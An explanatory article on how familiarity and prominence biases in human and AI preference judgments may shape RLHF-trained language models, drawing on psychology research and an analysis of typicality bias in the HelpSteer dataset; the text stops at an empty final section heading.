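# Familiarity and prominence bias in the human preference judgments used to train AI models

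## How judgments of answers become a model's behaviour

Language models such as ChatGPT learn partly from judgments of their answers. A person or another AI reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the one chosen. Familiarity and prominence bias is a suspected fault in these judgments, in which the judge tends to favour what it already knows.

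Suppose a user asks for a film in which a character relives the same day. One answer recommends *Groundhog Day*, the 1993 Hollywood comedy. The other recommends *Mirror for a Hero*, a Soviet drama from the late 1980s that few people outside Russia have seen. Both films fit the request, the descriptions are accurate and about equally long, and a viewer who knew both films would call the answers equally good. Unbiased judges would pick each answer about half the time. If actual judges pick *Groundhog Day* more often, something other than quality explains the difference, and a model trained on their choices may recommend the famous film even more often than they did. The question is whether this happens, and whether it also happens with wording, sources and opinions.

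### From base model to preference data

Training starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict text, so it continues a question instead of answering it. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Developers correct this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they train the model to imitate example answers until it replies like an assistant.

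Imitation can't teach a model that one acceptable answer is better than another, so developers collect preference data, records of which of two or more answers to the same prompt a judge rated better. Lambert explains that in Anthropic's early work, raters compared each pair on an eight-point scale, and the developers reduced the rating to a win or loss before training on it. The resulting record contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not the reason for the choice. A rater who loves *Groundhog Day* and a rater who suspected the model of inventing the Soviet film leave the same record. The chosen answer may also be wrong, since it only had to be rated above the alternative.

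How much such a choice reveals about the rater is disputed. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual method assumes that every rater already holds a preference and that the rating task captures it, but people often form a preference on the spot from whatever cue is available. When they removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that raters probably do hold stable preferences where one answer is clearly better. Neither answer in the film pair is clearly better, so a familiar title could easily decide the choice.

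### From choices to a score

No team of raters could judge every answer that a model writes during training. Developers therefore train a reward model on the preference data and let it judge in the raters' place. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, describe its job: it takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number for how preferable the response is. The numbers get their meaning from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

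P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Only the gap between them matters, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing, and if the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. If the *Groundhog Day* answer scores 1.4 and the other scores 1.0, the gap of 0.4 gives the *Groundhog Day* answer a 60% chance.

The formula can also be used to infer scores from choices. If raters pick the answer with the famous film in 60 of every 100 pairs of equally good answers, the reward model that best fits their choices scores the famous film's answer about 0.4 higher. Training lowers the average of −log P(chosen beats rejected) over the whole dataset, so any feature of the text that is more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones can earn a higher score, whatever the raters' reasons for choosing.

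Training a reward model on preference data can amplify a bias in that data, as answer length shows. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which the longer answer won 56–63% of the time across open preference datasets, while the scores of reward models trained on such data correlated strongly with length. Fame may not behave the same way, because length is much easier for a network to pick up.

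### Training against the score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. The language model writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Left to run freely, this would push the model toward whatever the reward model overrates, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point. The full objective is:

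maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

Training maximises the average reward r of answers y to prompts x, minus β times the distance between the model in training, π, and the model it started from, π_ref. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers written by π. A large KL coefficient β keeps the model near its starting point, while a small one lets it move further from it to increase the reward.

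Suppose the starting model names each of the two films half the time, and the reward gap is 0.4, as before. Moving to *Groundhog Day* in nine answers out of ten raises the average reward by 0.16 and produces a KL divergence of about 0.37. At β = 1, the penalty is more than twice the gain, so the move isn't worthwhile. At β = 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.04, well below the gain. In this example, the best policy at β = 1 names the famous film 60% of the time, as often as the raters chose it. At any smaller β, the best policy names it more often than the raters did.

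Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a shortcut to the same objective. The objective has an exact solution, in which each answer's starting probability is multiplied by exp(r/β) and then divided by a factor Z(x) that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving that for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so Z(x), which is the same for both answers to a prompt, cancels. The formula then gives the probability of the rater's choice in terms of the language model's own probabilities. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) trains the model on that expression directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Christian and colleagues note that DPO draws equivalent preference relationships from the data. Skipping the reward model therefore doesn't protect against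 bias in the raters' choices.

Preference training was once central to the whole process. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, Lambert counts about 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for RLHF. Recent recipes add long stages of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, so preference training is now one stage among several. But a request for a film recommendation has no checkable answer, and the judges' preferences probably still have much influence on how models answer requests of that sort.

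### Four forms of the bias

Comparing *Groundhog Day* with *Mirror for a Hero* tests whether a rater favours famous names. She might also prefer a recommendation written in stock phrases to one in fresher prose that is just as clear. If two answers make the same claim, she might prefer the one that cites a national newspaper to the one that cites a specialist's newsletter. Or she might mark down an answer that argues well for an unfashionable view. Familiarity bias is a preference for what one has met before or processes easily, and it bears most directly on wording. Prominence bias covers names, sources and opinions. Both terms apply only when the answers are equal in quality.

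Evidence for one form of this bias doesn't carry over to the others. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measures how typical a text is by its probability under a base model. An answer about a lesser-known film such as *Mirror for a Hero* can still score as highly typical, because the title is only four words and the rest may be ordinary English. Raters could therefore strongly prefer typical text without preferring better-known films.

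Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed 12,652 votes by people who compared two anonymous chatbots with web search. Answers that cited Wikipedia tended to lose, even though it is one of the best-known sources (Bradley-Terry coefficient −0.071). Answers that cited technical sites, community platforms or social media tended to win (coefficients between 0.057 and 0.073). These effects are correlational and small; a shift of 0.07 turns an even contest into roughly 52 to 48. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too old for a query about current events. If so, users were favouring sources that suited the question, and how well known the source was had little effect.

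If most raters share a view and each prefers answers that agree with her, the pooled votes will favour that view even though no rater cares whether it is popular.

### What "apart from quality" demands

In ordinary data, answers about famous subjects tend to be better. A language model is trained on far more text about *Groundhog Day* than about *Mirror for a Hero*, so its answer on the famous film is likely to be fuller and contain fewer mistakes. A simple count of wins would therefore favour famous names even if the raters were indifferent to fame. A test for familiarity bias has to separate fame from quality, ideally by changing only the familiar element. This is feasible for a citation or a turn of phrase, but harder for a film, because the description must change along with the title, and someone who knows both films must then confirm that the answers are equally good.

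Zhang and colleagues used existing ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness separately. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, to test whether the more typical answer in a pair got the higher helpfulness rating. This largely rules out factual errors as the explanation for any such preference, but it doesn't rule out clarity, completeness and tone, which are legitimate parts of helpfulness and may well go with typical wording. The French government's public site for comparing chatbots has the same difficulty with its votes. *compar:IA* (2026) warns that the effect of an answer's style is hard to separate from genuine preference when users may ask anything.

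The tilt toward familiar names may also be reasonable. A source may be well known because it has been reliable, and a film may be famous because many people enjoyed it. A rater who has heard of only one of two equally good films can't tell that they are equally good, but she knows that the familiar one exists, and language models sometimes invent titles. Choosing the familiar name is sensible, and the rule may work well over all the pairs she judges even if it rejects some equally good obscure answers. To show that raters rely too much on familiarity, a study would need pairs in which the obscure answer is better by a known amount, not just equally good, so that it could measure how much quality a rater will give up for a familiar name.

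Raters rely on fame because they lack time and knowledge. Even when that is reasonable, training a model to do the same can be a mistake. The model may have good information about the obscure film, and it will apply the preference it learned from raters to everyone who asks.

### Human raters and AI judges

Human raters include paid annotators, who often judge answers to someone else's request, and users, who vote on answers to their own. Annotators could favour famous films more than users do, because a user knows her own taste while an annotator has to guess what a typical user would like, and a famous title is the safer guess.

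AI models make many of the preference judgments used in training. Lambert estimates that one human judgment costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. Some open datasets use the cheaper AI judgments. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) lists Chatbot Arena and PKU-SafeRLHF as based on human rankings, and UltraFeedback and VLFeedback as based on AI rankings. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in *UltraFeedback* (2023), which became a standard resource for DPO. *OpenGenAlign* (2025) took the majority of three verdicts from OpenAI's o3 model, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also used a large language model in place of human annotators. A preference for famous names in these AI judgments would matter for models trained on the data, but it could not establish anything about human preferences.

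High average agreement between AI judges and people is weak evidence that the two are interchangeable. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed with one another on nearly 80% of 300 sampled pairs. Agreement between humans and AI judges was about as high, reaching 90% in the best case, and AI judges agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. But most ordinary pairs contain a better answer, so these averages give little evidence of how judges choose when quality is equal. The high agreement among AI judges could also come from a shared bias. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy with little bias, while AI data has little noise and more bias.

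AI judges may have their own bias toward popularity. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions in which every wrong option was more popular than the right one. In every model family, correct choices were associated with less popular options, with average correlations from −0.76 to −0.95. Part of this result comes from the design, because any mistake meant choosing a more popular option, so the correlations don't directly measure how strongly the models prefer popular options.

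The meaning of "bias" varies in this literature too. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines it as any difference between the AI's probability of preferring an answer and the human one. By that definition, an AI judge that ignored fame would count as biased wherever people favour fame.

Outsiders don't know what mix of human and AI judgments is used to train the leading commercial models. Companies guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Claims about what human raters reward therefore rest on a handful of public datasets, collected from particular people for particular purposes.

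## Why people prefer what they already know

A rater may pick the *Groundhog Day* answer over an equally good one for any of several reasons. She may have come to like a title she has seen many times, find the answer easier to read, believe its claims because she has heard them before, or reason that a film she has heard of is probably better. Psychologists have studied each of these tendencies separately, mostly with materials far simpler than a chatbot's answer, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

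### Repeated exposure

The mere exposure effect is a rise in liking that comes from encountering something repeatedly, with no reward attached. Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, set the pattern for later experiments. He told 72 people that they were learning to pronounce foreign words, and showed them twelve seven-letter "Turkish" words that meant nothing to them. Each person saw some words once, others 2, 5, 10 or 25 times, and two not at all. They then guessed, on a seven-point scale, whether each word meant something good or bad. Zajonc varied which words each group saw often, so that a pleasant-sounding word couldn't produce the result by itself. For all twelve words, people who had seen the word at least five times rated it better than people who had seen it at most twice. If exposure made no difference, that would happen about once in 4,000 tries.

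Practice also made the words easier to pronounce, so Zajonc replaced them with Chinese-like characters that people only looked at. Eleven of the twelve characters showed the effect. He then showed people yearbook photographs of men and asked how much they might like each man. Nine of the twelve faces showed the effect.

Zajonc found the same pattern in everyday tastes. High-school students in the American Midwest liked apples and roses, whose names are common in print, far more than mangoes and cowslips. But he conceded that growers may plant many roses because people like them. In *BRAND* (2024), a database of ratings, better-known brands were also better liked (r = 0.73), but they too may have become well known because people liked them. Only an experiment can show that the exposure came before the liking.

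Each extra exposure has less effect than the one before. In Zajonc's data, ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from one exposure to ten should raise ratings as much as going from ten to a hundred. Adding ten exposures to a thousand should raise them less than half a percent as much as going from one to ten. Zajonc used this to explain why other researchers found no effect when they repeated ordinary English words, because the participants had already met those words perhaps a thousand times. By the same reasoning, mere exposure should help *Groundhog Day* most against a film the rater has never heard of, and much less against one she knows fairly well. It should have little effect on the choice between two answers that both consist of everyday words.

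Across 268 exposure curves from 81 articles, liking first rose and then fell with repeated exposure, at least for things people saw rather than heard. *Headlines win elections* (2023), an experiment on fictitious news and voting, notes that exposure reliably increases liking at about 10 presentations, but that the effect reverses for some kinds of material, especially from 30 onward. An annotator who reads chatbot answers all week could well see a stock opening phrase more than 30 times.

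One of Zajonc's original results has failed to replicate. Young (2022), in *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often*, reports four experiments by Jason Chow and colleagues, each with 50 younger and 50 older adults. Participants saw 24 faces, some more often than others. After a short break, they saw those faces again along with 24 new ones and rated how much they would like each person. Repetition made no difference in either age group. The procedure could detect a preference, since both groups liked younger faces more. Chow's team suggested that people may be unwilling to judge a stranger by a photograph, in which case the effect would still hold for songs or pictures. They also suggested that the effect may have shrunk as researchers have tested it more widely.

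### Ease of processing

Repetition makes things easier to take in, and people may like that ease. *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman, 2004) builds a general theory on this idea. Processing fluency is the ease of taking something in, from making out a shape to grasping a meaning. According to the theory, easy processing feels mildly pleasant, and people mistake this feeling for a reaction to the thing itself. They therefore judge the thing more favourably, unless they have reason to think the feeling came from somewhere else.

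If that is right, anything that makes a picture or word easier to process should make people like it more, even when they see it only once. In one experiment the three psychologists showed people slightly degraded pictures of everyday objects. Just before each picture they flashed an outline of either the same object or a different one, too briefly for anyone to notice. People recognised the pictures faster after a matching outline, and also liked them more. Winkielman and a colleague got a similar result by showing a word before each picture. People liked a picture more when the word was closer to it in meaning, so they preferred a dog after "dog" to a lock after "key", and a lock after "key" to a desk after "snow". There is also some evidence from facial sensors that the pleasure is real. Within three seconds, and before people had given any rating, the sensors recorded more activity in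 the muscle used for smiling when the pictures were easier to process.

The effect can disappear when people have another explanation for their good feeling, but an explanation for the ease alone may not be enough. In a repeat of the word-and-picture experiment, the researchers played odd background music. Participants who were told that the music might affect how easily things came to mind still preferred the pictures that followed related words. The preference vanished among those who were told that the music might affect their feelings about the pictures. Warning raters that smooth prose is easy to read might therefore do little, while warning them that it is pleasant to read might do more. This is a guess, because the experiment used pictures and music rather than prose. Reber and colleagues also expect fluency to have the most influence when it is surprising, so its effect should be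 weaker on raters, who expect chatbots to write smoothly.

People and animals tend to turn toward new things before familiar ones, which seems to contradict a preference for the familiar. Zajonc replied that looking at something isn't the same as liking it. He cited measurements in which the nonsense words, characters and faces that people explored most were the ones that others liked least, with correlations between −0.60 and −0.69. His reply doesn't fully settle the question, because some people do enjoy difficulty. Graf and Landwehr (2017), in *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest*, cite research that links preference to things that are hard to process, and they distinguish the pleasure of an easy object from the interest of a harder one. A rater choosing the "better" answer could go by either, and an instruction to reward helpfulness doesn't specify which.

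### Typical examples

A rater has usually read thousands of answers similar to the one she is judging but almost never that exact answer, so research on typical members of a category is more relevant to wording than research on exact repetition. People tend to find average faces attractive, for example, as well as typical dogs, birds, cars and watches.

*Prototypes Are Attractive Because They Are Easy on the Mind* (Winkielman, Halberstadt and colleagues, 2006) tested whether people find prototypes attractive because they are easy to process. It used dot patterns so that health and mate choice could not play a part. Each prototype was eight dots placed at random on a grid, and its variants had those dots shifted by smaller or larger amounts. Sixty-eight students studied 80 variants of two prototypes, labelled "Acks" and "Blubs". They then rated 120 new patterns for attractiveness, and finally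 sorted them into Acks and Blubs as fast as they could.

The students found a pattern less attractive the further it was from its prototype (r = −0.37) and the longer it took them to sort (r = −0.48). Holding sorting time constant weakened the correlation between distance and attractiveness to −0.20. In a repeat with 66 students and patterns based on a square and a diamond, the same adjustment weakened it from −0.80 to −0.62. Ease of sorting therefore accounts for some, but not all, of the preference for typical patterns. The correlations look large partly because averaging over dozens of people removes most of the noise. A single person's choice between two patterns would be much harder to predict.

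Typicality can also make people like a thing less. Vogel, Ingendahl and Winkielman (2020), in *The Architecture of Prototype Preferences*, repeated the dot-pattern procedure but showed each pattern beside a photograph. One category always came with pleasant photographs, such as a puppy, and the other with unpleasant ones, such as a dental treatment. In the pleasant category, students rated the prototype 6.30 on a nine-point scale and new variants 6.00. In the unpleasant category the order reversed, with 4.01 for the prototype and 4.20 for the variants. A second experiment, in which nobody mentioned categories, gave the same reversal. A third also measured sorting times. People sorted typical patterns faster in both categories, but faster sorting went with more liking in the pleasant category and less in the unpleasant one.

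Vogel and colleagues found no general preference for typical patterns in any of the three experiments, which seriously weakens the prediction that raters will favour typical text. The most typical answer should benefit if a rater likes the way chatbots write, but suffer if she associates that style with padding and evasion. The gap between the two categories was about ten times as large as the gap between a typical and a less typical pattern, so what raters think of a style probably matters far more than how typical an answer is of it.

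### Repeated claims

People also tend to believe a statement more if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants first read a list of statements that few people could confirm or deny. Later they rate the truth of a second list that mixes old statements with new ones. The old statements get higher ratings on average, whether or not they are true.

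Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They corrected for small studies with null results that seemed to be missing from the literature, and estimated that repetition raised truth ratings by about 0.37 of a standard deviation (g = 0.37, 95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement would outscore a new one roughly 60% of the time. Most of the studies had no preregistered plan, which leaves room for selective reporting, but the studies better protected against it did not give significantly different results.

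The size of the effect depends mainly on what people were doing when they first encountered the statement. It was 0.47 after passive reading and 0.42 after an unrelated task, but only 0.10 when people had judged the statement's truth on first reading. When experimenters had indicated that a statement was false, for instance through feedback or an unreliable source, repetition on average made people believe it less. The effect was smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for standard statements such as trivia (0.41). Repetition doesn't reliably make wildly implausible statements more believable.

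General warnings that some statements might be false did not detectably change the effect of repetition, and Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which it persisted when participants had relevant knowledge or when the experimenters paid them for accuracy. The effect was at least as large for statements that kept only the gist of the original as for exact repetitions, though only 16 of the 366 measurements tested this.

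Much of this seems likely to apply to a rater. She will have picked up most of what she half-knows from articles and conversation, without stopping to judge whether it was true. When two answers disagree about something she can't check, the more familiar claim has an advantage, whether it is a fact or a popular misconception. But two answers to the same question often make mostly the same claims, and then familiarity favors neither.

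### Recognised names

People sometimes have to choose between two options knowing only that they have heard of one and not the other. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002), in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, proposed that people then use a simple rule, the recognition heuristic, and infer that the option they recognise scores higher on whatever they are judging. They asked 22 students in Chicago which of two German cities had more inhabitants, over hundreds of pairs. When students recognised only one city in a pair, they chose it about 90% of the time on average. In another experiment, students learned that some of the cities they recognised had no team in the top football league, which suggested that those cities were smaller. When one of these cities was paired with a city they did not recognise, they still chose the recognised one 92% of the time.

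The heuristic involves no liking, and it can be an excellent rule. Goldstein and Gigerenzer measured its accuracy with a quantity they called recognition validity:

α = R / (R + W)

Among pairs in which the person recognises exactly one object, R is the number in which that object scores higher, and W is the number in which it scores lower. For city size, α is well above one half, because newspapers write more about big cities. Knowing less can even improve accuracy. When the two researchers asked whether San Diego or San Antonio was larger, German students did better than Americans, since many of the Germans had heard only of San Diego and the Americans had to rely on what they knew about both cities.

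For films, α depends on the question. It may be high for "which film will most people enjoy?" and close to one half for "which film fits this unusual request?" When two answers are equally good, recognition can't do better than chance. The heuristic applies only when a person recognizes exactly one of the two names, and people can set recognition aside when they know something decisive. For example, they don't assume that the village they grew up in is larger than a Chinese city they have never heard of.

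### ChatGPT's poems against famous poets'

The experiments described so far used dots, pictures, single words or short statements. Porter and Machery (2024) came closer to a rater's task by asking people to judge complete texts. According to Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, they chose five fairly short and not very well-known poems by each of ten poets, including Chaucer, Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and T. S. Eliot. They then asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in the style of each poet and kept the first five, whatever their quality.

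In the first experiment, according to Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* (2024), 1,634 participants each read five poems by one poet and five ChatGPT imitations, and identified which were which about 46% of the time, slightly below chance. In the second, 696 other people rated a mixture of real and imitation poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. The researchers told a third of them that an AI had written the poems, a third that a human had, and the rest nothing. Those told nothing rated ChatGPT's poems higher on average than the famous poets'. People who believed that a human had written the poems rated them higher than people who believed that an AI had, regardless of the real author.

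Porter and Machery's explanation is close to the fluency theory. They suggest that the AI poems are more straightforward, and so convey a mood or theme more clearly to readers who don't have the time or interest to analyse a difficult poem. When participants in the guessing experiment explained their answers, they said "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems. Few of them knew much about poetry, and 90.4% read it a few times a year or less. Davis, who thinks the AI poems are terrible, agrees with the explanation. By his count, all but two of the 49 original imitations have a simple alternating beat, and 42 are written in four-line stanzas. The imitations also use easier vocabulary than the poets did and contain no literary or historical allusions.

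Porter and Machery's two sets of poems differed in rhyme, subject and mood as well as difficulty, and any of these could have produced the higher ratings. The laboratory experiments are better tests of fluency because they make the same material easier to read without changing anything else. Davis also points out that most of the chosen poets didn't write for a mass audience, and that Longfellow, Kipling or Robert Frost might have done better against the machine. The two sets also differed in quality, because clarity is a merit for a reader who wants to know what a poem is about, and she isn't making a mistake by rewarding it.

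The study also isn't wholly independent of the preference judgments it might help explain, because OpenAI had already trained ChatGPT on such judgments. Its poems may be easy and regular partly because earlier raters liked text of that kind. The result is still relevant to preference data, since many raters aren't experts in the subject of the answers they compare. The group that preferred ChatGPT's poems didn't know who had written any of them, so famous names can't explain the preference.

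### What carries over to a rater's work

Raters often compare two long texts in limited time, and many of the claims in those texts are hard to check. The evidence is mixed on whether these three conditions all strengthen every effect.

Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference in the illusory truth effect between people who had five seconds or less to judge a statement and people who could take as long as they liked. Time pressure may therefore not make raters more likely to believe familiar claims. But those experiments used single sentences. A hurried rater comparing two answers of several hundred words each may skip checking them and so rely more on what she recognises, though no experiment described here tested that.

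Longer answers could strengthen or weaken the effect of fluency. A long answer gives the rater many better grounds for a decision than a pleasant feeling, and Winkielman and colleagues note that people may not rely on fluency when they have more informative cues. But answers can differ in ease of processing far more than two dot patterns do, and a dense paragraph takes effort to read. The poetry study suggests that readers judge a text less favorably when it takes more effort, though preferring the clearer of two answers isn't necessarily a bias.

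Raters are in a situation most like the laboratory experiments when they judge claims that are hard to check. Researchers who study illusory truth deliberately choose statements that participants can't verify, and the recognition heuristic applies to people who know little else about the options. These two effects are therefore the most plausible ones to carry over to preference judgments, where illusory truth would favor familiar claims and the recognition heuristic would favor famous names. Both should weaken when raters look things up. Users who vote on answers to their own questions may be less affected than annotators, at least when they ask about subjects they know.

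Applying mere exposure to preference data takes more extrapolation. It could make raters like a well-known name somewhat more, but a replication with faces failed and the effect declines after many repetitions, so its size is hard to predict, as is its direction for overused phrases. The liking for typical examples is even harder to apply. The experiments behind it used eight dots on a grid, and a few dozen unpleasant photographs were enough to reverse the preference. Many raters have now read a lot of chatbot prose, and whether they like a typical example probably depends on what they have come to think of that prose.

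## Do raters reward typical text?

Ratings of real chatbot answers are better evidence of whether raters like typical prose than experiments with dot patterns, which can't settle the question. Researchers can calculate how probable each answer is under a base model and check whether raters favoured the more probable ones. Zhang and colleagues published the main measurement of this kind in October 2025. They concluded that raters favour typical text and that the bias is pervasive, but their figures support a narrower claim.

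### The model behind the measurement

Zhang and colleagues assume that the reward raters give an answer is the sum of its true usefulness, a bonus for typicality, and noise:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the true usefulness of answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability of that answer under a base model. The typicality weight α (unrelated to the recognition validity α for German cities) sets how much the reward rises with typicality when usefulness stays the same. If α is zero, raters are indifferent to typicality. The noise ε depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when raters compare two answers to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, their choice then depends on the gap in usefulness plus α times the gap in typicality.

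Nobody can observe true usefulness, so Zhang and colleagues used the correctness ratings in HelpSteer, a dataset made by the chip company NVIDIA, as a substitute and treated the helpfulness ratings as the reward. About 200 American annotators rated 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023, *HelpSteer*). In the 6,874 pairs with equal correctness ratings, the usefulness gap is zero, so typicality is the only factor left in the model to explain why one answer got the higher helpfulness rating.

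Zhang and colleagues calculated the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) for each answer in these pairs, using two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5.

### What the estimates mean

| Base model | Pairs | α | Odds ratio per standard deviation | Change in win probability, −1 to +1 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6,874 with equal correctness | 0.57 | 1.42 | 17 points |
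| GLM 4.5 | 6,874 with equal correctness | 0.65 | 1.47 | 19 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28,283, adjusted for correctness | 0.46 | 1.80 | 28 points |
| GLM 4.5 | 28,283, adjusted for correctness | 0.49 | 1.83 | 29 points |

An α of 0.57 means that each unit of typicality gap multiplies the more typical answer's odds of winning by e^0.57, or about 1.8. A one-unit gap is large, because it means one answer's tokens are, on average, 2.7 times as probable as the other's. The odds ratio of 1.42 is for a more realistic gap of one standard deviation, which is about 0.6 units in this data. If two answers would otherwise have even odds, the one that is more typical by this amount gets the higher helpfulness rating about 59% of the time.

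The change of 17 to 19 points spans two standard deviations, from an answer one standard deviation less typical than its rival, which wins about 41% of the time, to one that is one standard deviation more typical. The gain over an even contest is about 9 points. Both estimates are nearly eight or more standard errors from zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on all 28,283 pairs, adjusting for differences in correctness, and described the effects as slightly smaller. The α values are smaller, but the odds ratios per standard deviation are larger. Both can be true only if the typicality gaps in the full set are about twice as wide as in the matched pairs. So answers that differ in correctness also tend to differ more in typicality. This would make sense if bad answers were often improbable, and it is a first hint that typicality and quality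 are hard to separate.

These estimates, including the 59%, also leave out pairs of equally correct answers that got the same helpfulness score. HelpSteer's raters scored each answer separately. Zhang and colleagues paired the answers afterwards and looked at which had the higher helpfulness score, which can't be done for ties. With four answers to each prompt, the dataset should contain more than 50,000 pairs, so the missing ones were presumably ties. Correctness and helpfulness ratings are closely correlated in HelpSteer (r = 0.85), so many equally correct answers probably tied on helpfulness too.

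The equation and the regression also use different units. In the equation, α multiplies the log-probability of the whole answer, but in the regression it multiplies the average log-probability per token. For an answer of 100 tokens, a common length in HelpSteer, the first is 100 times the second. Zhang and colleagues use the same equation to derive a formula for how strongly training narrows a model's output, but the estimate of 0.57 can't be used in that formula without conversion.

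### Typical, or just better written?

The weakest step is assuming that only correctness makes an answer useful, because clarity, coherence, length and tone may all change the answer's probability under a base model.

Coherence is the most obvious problem. Wang and colleagues, who created HelpSteer, automatically measured the coherence of their finished models' answers using perplexity under a base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token, so low perplexity means high typicality. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure familiarity with the same quantity that Wang and colleagues use to measure a form of quality. Raters have good reason to value coherence, and in HelpSteer it correlates with helpfulness at 0.63.

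The way NVIDIA produced the answers adds to this worry. A single model with 43 billion parameters wrote all of them, choosing words partly at random so that each prompt got four different answers. An improbable answer from such a model is more likely to come from an unlucky word choice that led to a clumsy sentence or a change of subject than from an original style. A preference for the smoother answer is therefore little evidence of how raters would treat a fresh but well-written description of *Groundhog Day*.

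Probability also depends on the prompt. HelpSteer's prompts average about 2,500 characters, because many of them include a text to summarise, rewrite or search for facts. An answer that stays close to that text will tend to be more probable under the base model and may also be a better summary, even if the rater has never met anything in it before. Length could also have an effect, since words late in an answer are often easier to predict than early ones, and HelpSteer's raters gave somewhat higher helpfulness scores to more verbose answers (r = 0.26).

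Zhang and colleagues could have checked some of this, because HelpSteer has separate ratings for coherence, complexity and verbosity, but they adjusted only for correctness. Wang and colleagues' figures offer indirect evidence for the typicality explanation. Correctness alone accounts for 72.7% of the variation in helpfulness (the square of its correlation), and adding the other three ratings raises this only to 73.0%. If differences in coherence were behind the typicality effect, one would expect the coherence ratings to add more. But this comparison is across all the answers, not within pairs, and the ratings can easily miss small differences in clarity, because they use a five-point scale on which the average answer scored 3.3 out of 4.

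The correctness ratings are imperfect too, and their flaws could bias the estimate in either direction. Two answers that both score 3 may not be equally correct. If the more typical one is usually slightly more accurate, α comes out too high. Typical wording may also make an answer seem more accurate than it is. The correctness ratings then already include some of the bias, and matching on them hides it, so α comes out too low.

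### How far raters rely on surface cues

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found that tone can distort judgments of accuracy. They told several language models to sound either authoritative or cautious, and did not show raters these instructions. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers' overall quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive each answer was. The researchers then checked a sample of answers themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but missed more in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer.

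In a related test, Hosking and colleagues had some crowdworkers rate answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Being irrelevant doesn't make an answer less true. The crowdworkers were instructed to judge truth regardless of the prompt, but they still marked these answers as less factual. A bad overall impression seems to lower ratings of specific qualities, so any correctness rating is a doubtful control. NVIDIA's annotators may have done better, since they had to take a training course and pass a test on 35 sample answers.

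Assertive answers also got higher quality scores (r = 0.68), although Hosking and colleagues caution that answers could seem more assertive because they are good. Assertive text isn't necessarily typical, so raters can rely on surface cues like assertiveness without relying on typicality. Answers in more complex language also tended to get higher quality scores (r = 0.53), whereas the fluency theory would predict a preference for simpler ones.

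Some ratings don't seem to reflect the answer at all. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of scores that one person had given to the same or nearly the same exchange. In 136 of those pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator rated the same routine reply to "Hello" three times, with scores of 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the researchers compared scores for differently worded requests with the same meaning. The scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases, though they were within 15 points in 70.8%.

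Purely random scoring couldn't create the HelpSteer result. It would add noise to the ratings and pull α toward zero, so attentive raters' preference for typical text could be stronger than estimated. The finding that wording can change a rating when the meaning stays the same matters more for familiarity. A rater with no firm view may base her score on smooth, expected phrasing. However, Ghafouri and colleagues did not test typicality, and they compared the wording of users' requests, not of a model's answers.

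### Other datasets

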